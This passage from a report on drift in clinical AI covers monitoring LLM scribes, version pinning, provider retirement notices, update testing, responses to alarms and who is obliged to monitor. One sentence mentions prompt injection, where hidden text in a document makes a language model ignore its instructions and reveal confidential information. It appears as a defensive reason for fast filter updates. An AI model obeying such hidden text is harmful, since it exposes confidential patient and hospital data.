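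The researchers drew notes at random to create many artificial sequences of 100 notes from before the update followed by 150 from after it, and used 30 other earlier notes for calibration. All the adaptive monitors, which revised their guesses as notes arrived, raised the alarm substantially sooner than the fixed ones. The combined monitor and the one based on numbers were fastest, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. UCSF's operations team found the yes-or-no questions more useful because they pointed to what had changed. The monitor that used those questions cost about $14 per sequence in language-model fees.

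The change that set off the alarm was an improvement. In one sequence, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%, and many rheumatologists reported that the new drafts were better organised, less cluttered and more precise about medication. A hospital that automatically switched off a model after such an alarm would have lost these gains.

The medication results are less clear. The answers to one question indicated that drafts with missing or wrong details of medication, treatment or procedures fell from 59% to 43%. The answers to another indicated that doctors' corrections of inaccurate information, such as medication orders, rose from 54% to 74%. Both differences are probably exaggerated, because the software selects questions whose answers changed. Doctors with less clutter to delete may have had more time for corrections, or the new version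 may have introduced errors of its own. To find out which explanation is right, reviewers would have to compare drafts from before and after the update with recordings of the consultations.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms in clinical use. The software placed no bets during the first 75 notes of each sequence, so a false alarm could occur only in the 25 notes between then and the update. The researchers measured false alarms over longer periods on restaurant reviews and bird photographs. In a clinic, a new doctor who edits heavily could set off the monitor even if the scribe had not changed. At this department's rate of five notes a day, it would also take three weeks to collect 30 calibration notes and wait for another 75, and an update during that time could go unnoticed for longer.

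The monitor also depends on a language model that the model's provider can change. If the model begins to answer the yes-or-no questions differently, new notes will seem to differ from the calibration set, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. Zhou and colleagues leave this problem to future work. In the meantime, a hospital can check the model as it would an LLM judge, by regularly rerunning it on stored cases, here the calibration notes.

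## What preventing drift in foundation models would require

A hospital can prevent some of the changes described in the previous section by itself. To prevent others, it needs the provider's agreement or a model that it runs on its own computers.

| Source of change | What would stop it | Who can do it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Version pinning | The provider | Yes, for a limited time and not in chat products |
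| The provider retires the model | Reserved capacity, or a copy of the weights | The provider or the hospital | Sometimes by negotiation, or with an open model |
| The provider changes filters, hardware or default settings | A contract that covers them, or a model the hospital runs | The provider or the hospital | Not in standard contracts |
| Prompts, documents or tools change | Approving and testing every change | The hospital | Yes |
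| Medical knowledge changes | Dated sources that someone keeps current | The hospital | Partly, because the model may not follow them |
| Patients change | Nothing | Nobody | No |

### Where a hospital can pin a version

Version pinning keeps a system on one identified version of a model until the deployer approves another. A hospital can do this if its software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), where each request can name a dated version. Staff who use a chat product have to choose from the models it offers.

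OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and set 14 October as the date it would leave ChatGPT. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers would have to switch to another model, while developers could keep using GPT-5.5 through the API. OpenAI's list of API retirements, which includes notices up to 10 November, gives no shutdown date for the general GPT-5.5 model. A hospital that had built its own software on the model could therefore keep using it, but one whose staff used ChatGPT could use it for about six months.

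Hospitals should expect the model behind OpenAI's health product to change too. TestingCatalog reports that ChatGPT for Healthcare launched in January 2026 on GPT-5.2 models. One of these, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was due to leave ChatGPT on 5 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* now describes the product as using the company's "latest healthcare-optimized models". In ordinary Enterprise workspaces, administrators can turn on older models only during a transition period (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

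A vendor can also change a model that it continues to offer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write more naturally and use fewer long bulleted lists. A hospital whose staff pasted the model's bulleted medication lists into records would have had to adjust, even though most users would welcome the change.

Pinning through the API is more reliable, but it doesn't rule out drift. Four of the six companies that Facchini examined offer pinned names. Only Anthropic promises unconditionally that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. When Facchini repeated his start-up test on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after five weeks, the model's preference for founders from elite universities had grown from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same name. He ran the test only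 once on each date, so he can't tell whether the model had changed or its answers normally vary that much.

Providers can also break a pinned model by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. No contract can rule out such faults, so a hospital with a pinned model still has to repeat its tests regularly.

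### An update test in six steps

Pinning gives a hospital time to test the next version before it reaches patients. Suppose a language model drafts 500 clinical notes a day. The hospital could test a new version as follows:

1. It runs a regression set, a fixed collection of its own past cases, on the old and new versions. It groups the cases by type of harm, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a list that the record system can't read.
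2. It adds cases from the past few weeks, which reflect current patients and which nobody has used to adjust the prompts.
3. It runs each case several times on both versions to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
4. It compares the results with limits that it set before the test began, one for each type of harm.
5. It runs the new version silently beside the old one for four weeks, on live cases.
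6. It releases the new version to 5% of notes, then to a quarter, a half and all of them, spending about a week at each stage. It stops if the results exceed a limit.

Chishti and colleagues propose steps 1, 3 and 4 for companies that build software on language models. In one of their examples, the new version must pass more than 95% of one group of tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and never write insecure code. They tried the approach on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming requests three to five times. Code for logins and database queries stayed stable across versions, but requests for structured data often went wrong. One version wrote in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its output in extra fields. An average over all requests would have partly hidden these failures.

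The trial was small, the team graded much of it by hand, and the Anthropic website they used did not identify the exact model version. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The team took this as a sign of a silent change, but chance could also explain it, because identical requests sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their limits by intuition and say that the number of runs needed is an open question.

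If a model makes an error on a case one time in five, three runs of that case will miss the error about half the time, five runs about a third of the time, and ten runs 11% of the time. A hospital should therefore run the most repetitions on the cases where an error would be most dangerous.

The test also has to measure more than the fault the old version had. In Facchini's study, the gap in how often DeepSeek funded elite and other founders grew from 7 percentage points in the old model to 33 in the new one. A test that looked only at the founders who were funded would have missed this and made the new model seem fairer, because the gap in the amounts they received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. Similarly, a new version of a scribe might misstate fewer doses because it leaves more drugs out.

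### How many cases the test needs

Severe errors are rare, so showing that their rate is below a limit takes many notes. Suppose the hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 contains a severe error. The formula used earlier for expert review, here (1 − 0.001)^n = 0.05, gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 notes without a severe error. A test that allows one severe error needs about 4,700 notes, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300. The hospital has to choose the number of allowed errors beforehand, because adding notes after each failure would give a bad version extra chances to pass.

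A good version can easily fail this test. If its true rate of severe errors is 1 in 3,000 notes, a third of the allowed rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 notes without one. A test of 10,500 notes that allows up to five severe errors gives the same assurance, and this version would have an 86% chance of passing it.

Repeated runs can't replace separate cases. If the hospital runs 300 cases ten times each, it gets 3,000 answers, but the answers to the same case tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between answers to the same case is 0.5, the 3,000 answers provide about as much information as single answers to 545 separate cases.

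Experts would need 500 hours to read 3,000 notes at 10 minutes each. An LLM judge could reduce that if it caught 90% of severe errors and wrongly flagged 5% of good notes, roughly what Mayo Clinic's judge achieved on errors of all kinds. The hospital would then need about 3,330 notes to make up for the errors the judge missed, but experts would read only the 170 or so that it flagged, which would take 28 hours. The hospital can count on this reduction only if it has first shown that the judge catches severe errors that often.

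Common errors need far fewer cases if both versions work on the same ones. Suppose the old version makes an important error in 5% of notes and the new one in 7%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 92% | 3% |
| Old version wrong | 1% | 4% |

If the hospital tested each version on different notes, it would need about 1,740 notes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With the same notes for both, the cases on which the versions agree cancel out. The number needed is

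n = [(1.645 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²)) / δ]²

where d is the share of notes that only one version gets right (4%) and δ is the difference in error rates (2 points). This gives about 620 notes. The hospital would expect about 19 that only the new version got wrong and 6 that only the old version got wrong. Experts would have to judge 1,240 drafts instead of 3,480.

The saving depends on the versions making mostly the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, d would rise to 11% and the hospital would again need about 1,740 notes. Pairing also doesn't help show that severe errors are below 1 in 1,000, because that limit applies only to the new version.

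The first stage of the release reveals only frequent faults. At 5% of 500 notes a day, the new version writes 175 notes in the first week. If none of them contains a given error, the error's true rate could still be 1.7%. A partial release is most useful for catching problems that earlier steps can't show, such as doctors misreading a new layout. Because the old version writes the other notes during the same weeks, a change in patients will affect both versions and won't look like a fault in the new one.

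### Whether providers give enough time

These steps take about 11 weeks: one for the regression set, two for the recent cases to be read by three full-time reviewers, four for the silent trial and four for the release. If the new version fails at the end and the hospital has to test another, the whole process takes 22 weeks, or about five months. The old version has to keep running throughout so that the hospital can go back to it.

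The table compares this with the notice companies state for their general-release models. All the terms except Microsoft's come from Facchini, who accessed them in October 2026.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | It gave 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027. |
| Mistral | 6 months | It gave 3 months' notice for a version of Mistral Large. |
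| Anthropic | 60 days | Its Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. |
| Microsoft, which hosts models from several companies | 60 days | It moved some users from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March 2026. |
| Google | None | It gave 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash. |
| Together AI, which hosts open models | 2 to 3 weeks | It removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026. |

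Six months would be enough for two attempts, but in both cases where Facchini could compare the actual notice with a stated period, the company gave half the stated period. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but Facchini found no reason given for the short notice on GPT-4.1. None of the standard contracts he read guarantees a stable model or a notice period, although large customers may be able to negotiate one.

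Microsoft makes firmer commitments. It says the weights of a general-release model are fixed and security patches to the surrounding software don't affect its outputs. It also sets a retirement date when it launches a model, normally 18 months ahead, and doesn't grant extensions. But it names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by then. Customers usually have about 90 days to test the replacement, which leaves time for one attempt. Those who pay for reserved capacity may have only about 30 days to test it in their own region.

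When Microsoft moved users from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the new model had not previously been available in Microsoft's region-only service. A hospital that had to keep patient records within one region could not have tested the new model there on real records before the switch, and would have had to test it elsewhere with invented or anonymised cases.

Microsoft's customers can refuse automatic upgrades, but their system then stops working on the date the model is retired. For a tool whose errors could injure patients, stopping is safer as long as staff know how to work without it, because they would notice the outage but might not notice that an upgraded tool had begun to leave out allergies. The 19 days when Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable show that hospitals need a way to work without a model even if it has not been retired.

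The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would leave the API on 11 December, and that summer it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out on 29 September according to endoflife.date. A hospital moving to that model had ten weeks between its release and GPT-5's retirement, slightly less than one test takes. GPT-6.2 Sol came out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, so a hospital can't test every release. It should choose a version with a long time left before retirement and skip the ones in between.

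A contract for a high-risk tool should therefore guarantee at least five months in which both versions run. It should also require the vendor to give notice of changes to filters and settings, and to report the exact model version in every response. If the hospital buys a scribe from a vendor that rents its model from another company, the vendor has to pass these rights on to the hospital. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to pay to reserve capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

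### Models the hospital runs itself

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If a hospital runs such a model on its own computers, nobody else can change or retire it. The hospital can keep every old version and return to any of them within minutes.

Staff can show that a file has not changed by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording hashes for data and code as well as for the model. It also recommends that developers state what will trigger an update and how to undo it. The paper's demonstration used 498,000 synthetic notes, so it tests the record-keeping, not whether a model is safe for patients. A hospital also has to record the software that runs the model and all its settings, because the same weights can give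 different answers under different settings.

Renting an open model from a hosting company doesn't give the hospital this control, as Together AI's removal of DeepSeek-V3.1 shows. But the hospital could move the same weights to another host, which it can't do with a closed model.

In return, the hospital takes over the provider's work of buying hardware, fixing security faults and keeping the service running at night. Smaller hospitals may find it more practical to share one installation, provided each can decide when to change versions.

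### Foundation models trained on health records

Hospitals can also run foundation models that learn from coded records of diagnoses, tests and treatments instead of text. These models turn a patient's history into a list of numbers, which a simple prediction model uses to estimate a risk. Because the foundation model learns from far more patients than any single prediction task provides, its summary of a patient may depend less on the clinical and recording practices of one period.

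Guo and colleagues tested this idea in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023). They trained foundation models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients from periods such as 2009–2012. They then used them to predict deaths in hospital, long stays, readmissions and transfers to intensive care in later years, and compared the results with those of a conventional regression based on counts of codes. In tasks where performance declined, the AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with the best type of foundation model, and by 7% with the regression. Performance declined less in models trained on more patients.

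This approach cut the loss by more than half but didn't remove it. The figures also measure how well the models ranked patients, while the studies discussed earlier found that risk estimates usually become inaccurate before rankings do. A hospital would still have to check and correct calibration.

A later study by the same group, *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records* (2024), moved a model trained at Stanford to other hospitals. After further training on local records, the model needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match a conventional model trained on all of them. The study tested transfer between hospitals, not over time. If the result also holds over time, a hospital could repair a model sooner after a change in treatment because it would need to wait for fewer outcomes.

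### Prompts and medical sources

A hospital can prevent most accidental changes to its own prompts by treating them like drug protocols. One person proposes a change, another approves it, and the new prompt has to pass the regression set before it goes live. The hospital should store the prompt, settings, documents and model version together as one numbered release, so that staff can restore them all at once if a fault appears. Restoring only the old model would pair it with a prompt written for the new one, a combination nobody has tested.

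It should also keep these materials outside the provider's products. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), Enterprise customers can no longer create custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions), and OpenAI will retire existing ones. A hospital that kept its regression set only on OpenAI's platform would have had to move it while also testing a replacement for GPT-5.

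Outdated medical knowledge needs a different remedy, because a frozen model can't learn a new guideline. The hospital can have the model search a library of approved documents and base its answers on them. Each document needs a date, a version number and an owner who replaces it when the guideline changes. If a library holds 400 guidelines and each changes every four years on average, about two will change each week. Checking for changes every three months would leave about 12 documents out of date at any time, while checking weekly would leave about one.

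Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that a private model on a hospital's own network can still be dangerous if its evidence is out of date. They recommend that such a system show how recent its evidence is, be readier to decline to answer, and refer difficult cases to a clinician. They also note that citations can make an answer look better supported than it is, since the model may have found an old document or the wrong one.

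Connecting the model to a live source keeps it from relying on outdated information. OpenAI gives the example of a pharmacy team that uses DailyMed, a public database of US drug labels, to confirm a drug's latest warnings. But an update to a live source can also change the tool's answers overnight, before anyone has tested them. For drug warnings, this risk is usually worth accepting, because an outdated warning can do more harm than an unexpected change in wording. The software should record which version of the label it used so that staff can later explain why an answer changed.

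### What freezing a model costs

A pinned model keeps its faults along with its strengths. Suppose the old version makes an important error in 5% of 500 notes a day and the new one in 4%. Over an 11-week test, about 385 more notes would contain important errors than if the new version had been used from the start, or somewhat fewer because the release is gradual. If the new version instead made errors in 7% of notes, releasing it untested would add 10 faulty notes a day until somebody noticed. Refusing the February update to their scribe would have left UCSF's rheumatologists without the improvements described earlier.

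Security is another reason not to freeze everything. Zhou describes how text hidden in a document can make a language model ignore its instructions and reveal confidential information. A provider that learns of such an attack has to block it at once, not wait 11 weeks for each customer's approval. A hospital should therefore accept emergency changes to filters but require immediate notice. It should then rerun its regression set the same day, because a filter that stops an attack may also make the model refuse legitimate questions about overdoses.

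Pinning also doesn't prevent drift caused by changes in the patient population. In the earlier example, the error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.2% because more patients arrived with long records, and it would have risen by the same amount with a frozen model.

A hospital can prevent most drift that starts with its own prompts and documents. It can also prevent sudden model changes by pinning a version through an API until the provider retires it. If it runs an open-weights model itself, it can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It cannot prevent changes in a provider's filters and infrastructure, in medical knowledge or in its patients, so it has to monitor for their effects and correct them. For tools that summarise medication or answer clinical questions, a pinned or hospital-run model is worth the extra work. For a tool that drafts routine letters, a chat product that changes every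 few months may be acceptable if someone reads each letter before it goes out.

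## Acting on an alarm, and who is obliged to

When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital doesn't yet know whether the model has got worse, what caused the change or which patients it has affected, but somebody has to decide whether to keep using the model that day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers can restrict or suspend a tool and order an update or retraining. One of them has to be reachable at night and at weekends, or a fault that appears on Friday evening may continue until Monday.

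### Seven steps after an alarm

1. Confirm that the data are sound. Staff check whether an input feed has broken, whether labels have arrived late and whether anyone has changed the monitor. They also rerun stored cases to see whether the model itself has changed.
2. Judge the danger. They estimate how many patients a day a real fault would affect, how badly, and whether clinicians would notice the errors in time.
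3. Restrict the model or switch it off. The hospital can withdraw it for one group of patients, return to the previous version or require a second check of every output.
4. Find the cause. Staff compare the date of the change with the hospital's records of new equipment, codes and software, and ask other users of the model whether they have seen the same thing.
5. Repair the fault with the simplest update that works.
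6. Retest the model on cases from after the fault began, using the limits set before launch. Someone who did not make the repair approves the model's return.
7. Trace the patients the faulty model affected.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing whether to recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a model based on the level of risk. Staff should start tracing patients as soon as they have restricted the model, even if they haven't found the cause, because late treatment may still help some of them.

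A hospital can trace affected patients much more easily once it knows the cause. In the screening example, the hospital detects a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% after 34 days. By then the model has cleared about 5,800 patients, and reading all their charts at 10 minutes each would take more than 950 hours. If the fault was a wrong unit in one input, the hospital can correct the stored values and run the model again. Suppose the new run flags an average of 5 patients a day whom the faulty run cleared, including 1.6 with the condition. Staff then have to contact 170 patients, 54 of whom have the condition. The new run won't find another 54 patients with the condition, whom the model would have missed even without the fault.

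This works only if the hospital stored every input, score and model version. Staff also have to go back to the start of the fault, which is earlier than the alarm. On a CUSUM chart, the usual estimate of the start is the last point where the sum was zero.

Duke Health in North Carolina has built part of this procedure into its ordinary safety reporting, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Staff who report an incident can flag that AI was involved. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the usual investigation, along with the tool's two named owners, one clinical and one technical. The reviewer records the severity, root cause and remedy, and the owners carry out the remedy. The flag speeds up the response to reported incidents, but clinicians report few of a model's errors, so monitoring alarms need to reach the same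 people.

### Switching off before the cause is known

Investigating an alarm can take days. In the meantime, the hospital may miss patients if it keeps using a faulty model or if it switches off a working one that would have found them.

Let s₀ be the model's normal sensitivity, s₁ the sensitivity it may have fallen to, and u the share of cases staff would find without it. Assume that staff rely on the alerts while the model is on. Switching off saves patients on average if the probability that the fall is real exceeds

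(s₀ − u) / (s₀ − s₁)

With a normal sensitivity of 80%, the thresholds are:

| Staff alone would find | If sensitivity may be 60% | If sensitivity may be 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | Keep the model on | 50% |
| 65% of cases | 75% | 25% |
| 75% of cases | 25% | 8% |

A hospital should therefore switch off a model on weaker evidence when the possible fault is severe or when staff can manage well without it. The formula counts only missed patients, so harm from unnecessary treatment, or a flood of alerts like the one in Michigan, is a further reason to switch the model off.

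A single alarm is weak evidence. If a serious fault occurs once every two years on average, only about one alarm in twelve is real, because the CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 raises a false alarm about every 68 days, or 11 times in two years. The first step of the procedure can change that probability within hours. If staff find that an essential laboratory feed has been empty since the morning, they should switch the model off at once, then look for the reason. If the data and the stored cases look normal, they can keep the model on, have experts read recent charts and decide the next day.

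Switching off a useful model can do serious harm. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego. In-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower after its launch, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths over five months. If the model caused the whole difference, switching it off for a month would lead to about four more deaths. However, the study only compared the periods before and after the launch, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

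### Staffing and practising the fallback

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan a substitute workflow before launch, so care can continue when a tool goes offline. The plan has to include staff time. If nurses at the screening hospital have to assess all 200 patients a day with a three-minute checklist, they will need 10 free hours a day between them.

Practice matters because staff may lose skills they no longer use. In the table above, a hospital whose staff find 65% of cases on their own can gain by switching off a model whose sensitivity has fallen to 60%. If their detection rate has slipped to 50%, the hospital has to keep the faulty model running. The hospital can rehearse safely by hiding the alerts from one ward for a shift while a second nurse watches them and steps in before a missed patient comes to harm. The rehearsal also gives an up-to-date estimate of u.

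*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends using the same removal plan if a model's supplier goes out of business or ends technical support. For models that keep learning and that nobody can monitor, it suggests a licence that expires after a short period unless the model passes its tests again.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both conventional and generative AI. The framework starts from the duty to act when a system fails and divides monitoring into three kinds. System integrity monitoring covers crashes, errors and the side effects of changes in the surrounding IT. Performance monitoring checks whether the model stays accurate as its inputs and medical practice change. Impact monitoring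 checks whether clinicians and patients still benefit from it.

For each system, a monitoring plan names the measures, the dates for reviewing them, the person who has to act and the action to take. An invented plan for the screening model could look like this:

| Kind | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action if the limit is passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Patients without a score | Every hour | IT engineer on call | Tell the wards to start the fallback, then repair the feed |
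| Performance | CUSUM chart of missed cases | Every day | The model's clinical owner | Check the data and decide within a day whether to restrict the model |
| Impact | Share of alerts that lead to treatment, and time to treatment | Every three months | Governance committee | Change the workflow or retire the model |

The third kind can reveal failures that the other two miss. Amusa and colleagues cite a study of an early warning score that produced 175,357 alerts in a year at two Duke hospitals. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. A chart of the score's accuracy could have stayed level throughout. Duke also used a model to predict readmissions, but staff lacked resources and a clear course of action, so they could help only about a quarter of the flagged patients.

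Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that some health systems don't have, and that departments can disagree about what counts as success. A department that wants fewer alerts and one that wants fewer missed cases could read the same chart differently, which is a reason to agree on the action before an alarm. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) stresses that executives need to sponsor this work and take part in the committees.

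Published examples of such programmes are still scarce. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that many governance frameworks exist but few come with data from real use. Amusa and colleagues found that few papers on deployed prediction models described ongoing monitoring.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best US figures come from an American Hospital Association survey conducted from April to September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records. Of those 1,587 hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% did not know whether they had evaluated or monitored any.

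Some authors cite the lower figure as if it were the total. For example, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of hospitals did any monitoring after launch. That figure leaves out the fifth of hospitals that monitored some or a few models.

Even so, 79% probably overestimates the share of hospitals that would notice drift. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, usually through their chief information officer, and a single check after launch could count as monitoring. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, most institutions used improvised methods. One informatician recalled that his institution had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then settled on checking at least once a year. The survey question also covered only predictive AI, although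 *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* suggests that language models have since become more common.

Hospitals often divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. In the survey, 74% named more than one accountable body, and a quarter named four. They most often named a special AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Several reviewers can catch more problems, but each may assume that another is watching. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend naming the individual who makes the final safety decision for each tool. They also advise keeping the team that runs a tool separate from the team that oversees it.

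Manufacturers may monitor more of their AI health tools after launch than a widely quoted figure suggests. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of the tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after launch. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which, as Price notes, covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The review counted devices whose public FDA documents included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, but a manufacturer can monitor a device without mentioning it in those documents.

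### Which duties are binding

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Report certain deaths and serious injuries | Binding |
| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Hospitals that choose to take part | Monitor and validate safety, among other things | Voluntary |
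| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Collect and analyse data on devices in use | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Monitor performance under a written plan | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Monitor operation, and suspend use if there is a risk | Postponed |
| Device regulations in Great Britain | Manufacturers | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents | Binding since June 2025 |

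In the United States, hospitals generally have ten working days to report a death or serious injury, and manufacturers usually have 30 days. These rules apply to events, so a slow loss of accuracy can go unreported if nobody connects it with an injury. Price points out that worse performance in one group of patients, or a poor fit with the hospital's workflow, falls outside regular reporting. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request created no duties.

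Many tools fall outside these rules. Joyce and colleagues explain that much administrative and documentation software, which can include AI scribes, is beyond the FDA's authority and sometimes beyond any federal regulation. The boundary also changes. In 2022 and again in 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device. A hospital can't use a tool's legal status to judge how dangerous its errors are, because a scribe that records the wrong dose can also injure a patient.

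The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry-led group. The guidance treats a loss of performance as a patient safety event, even if it is a near miss. In June 2026 the commission added a certification that covers monitoring, governance, data management, bias and training, but HIT Consultant (2026) reports that it is voluntary.

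The EU's AI Act will impose the clearest duty to switch a model off. Article 26 requires a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety approval, including many medical devices. Manufacturers of medical AI meanwhile must follow the Medical Device Regulation.

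In Britain, the device regulations put the main duty on manufacturers. Hospitals in England must also follow an NHS standard, DCB0160, which requires them to manage the clinical risks of the health software they install and to appoint a clinical safety officer. The British commission's recommendations on continuous monitoring, described earlier, would go further but are not law.

### Who should do the work

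*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised monitoring clinical AI. They differed on how to organise it. Among the national frameworks, two proposed regular audits and reports, and two proposed a national safety-monitoring system.

The provider knows the model best and is often the only one who can repair it. It can also spot a fault across many customers and analyse it once for all of them. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their records system, so a few companies could do this work for much of the market. But providers often lack the patients' outcomes, and they have a commercial reason to report good results. Inova received performance reports from its vendors, but according to TechTarget, each covered a single product, which made comparison difficult.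 Basic information is often missing too. Price cites a study of all 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, in which fewer than a third reported performance by sex, so a hospital that finds poor results among women may have no published figure to compare them with.

Hospitals have the outcome data, know how staff use a tool's output and can switch the tool off the same day. Joyce and colleagues argue that hospitals already have an ethical and legal obligation to manage such risks. The main argument against leaving the work to them is that many can't do it. By the estimates given earlier, each tool takes about nine hours a month to monitor, one to watch a dashboard and about eight to review 50 charts. For a small hospital with ten clinical tools, that is more than half of a full-time job. Extra funding also wouldn't give it enough patients to detect a decline quickly. At eight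 positive cases a day, the screening model's hospital needs 53 days of cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, but at one a day it would need 419.

A regulator can compel providers to share data and can protect patients at hospitals that don't monitor. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes keeping the cost down by concentrating on devices whose unpredictable outputs could cause real harm. One of its two mechanisms is periodic revalidation on existing test data. Because those data are fixed, revalidation would reveal a change in the model but not in a hospital's patients. Hospitals are wary of further regulation. In its response to a government request for information, the AHA, the hospital association that ran the survey, supports standards for AI after deployment but also asks the government to remove regulatory barriers.

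Organizations that serve many hospitals can give small ones the patient numbers they lack. But the American College of Radiology's registry covers only certain imaging tools, and the shared monitoring service FAMOS has so far run only in simulation. Hospitals may also hesitate to share evidence of their own errors. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that share it, and payment incentives through Medicare's quality measures.

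No single party has both the outcome data and the power to repair the model, so the parties need to divide the work in writing. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using purchase contracts for this. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a sepsis template with blank fields for how often to check each measure and whether the developer or the user should do it. A sensible contract would have the provider test each version, report changes and publish results by patient group. The hospital would check its data feeds, supply outcome data and decide when to switch the model off. A shared body would pool the results, and a regulator would require providers to take part.

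The Institute for Healthcare Improvement accepts that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It asks them at least to set a schedule, specify the measures and agree on thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. For low-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues consider simple user feedback and occasional reviews enough. For a tool whose errors could injure patients, even a small hospital also needs automatic checks of the data feed, regular results from the vendor and a fallback its staff have practised. If it can't arrange these alone or with a larger partner, it should not install the tool.
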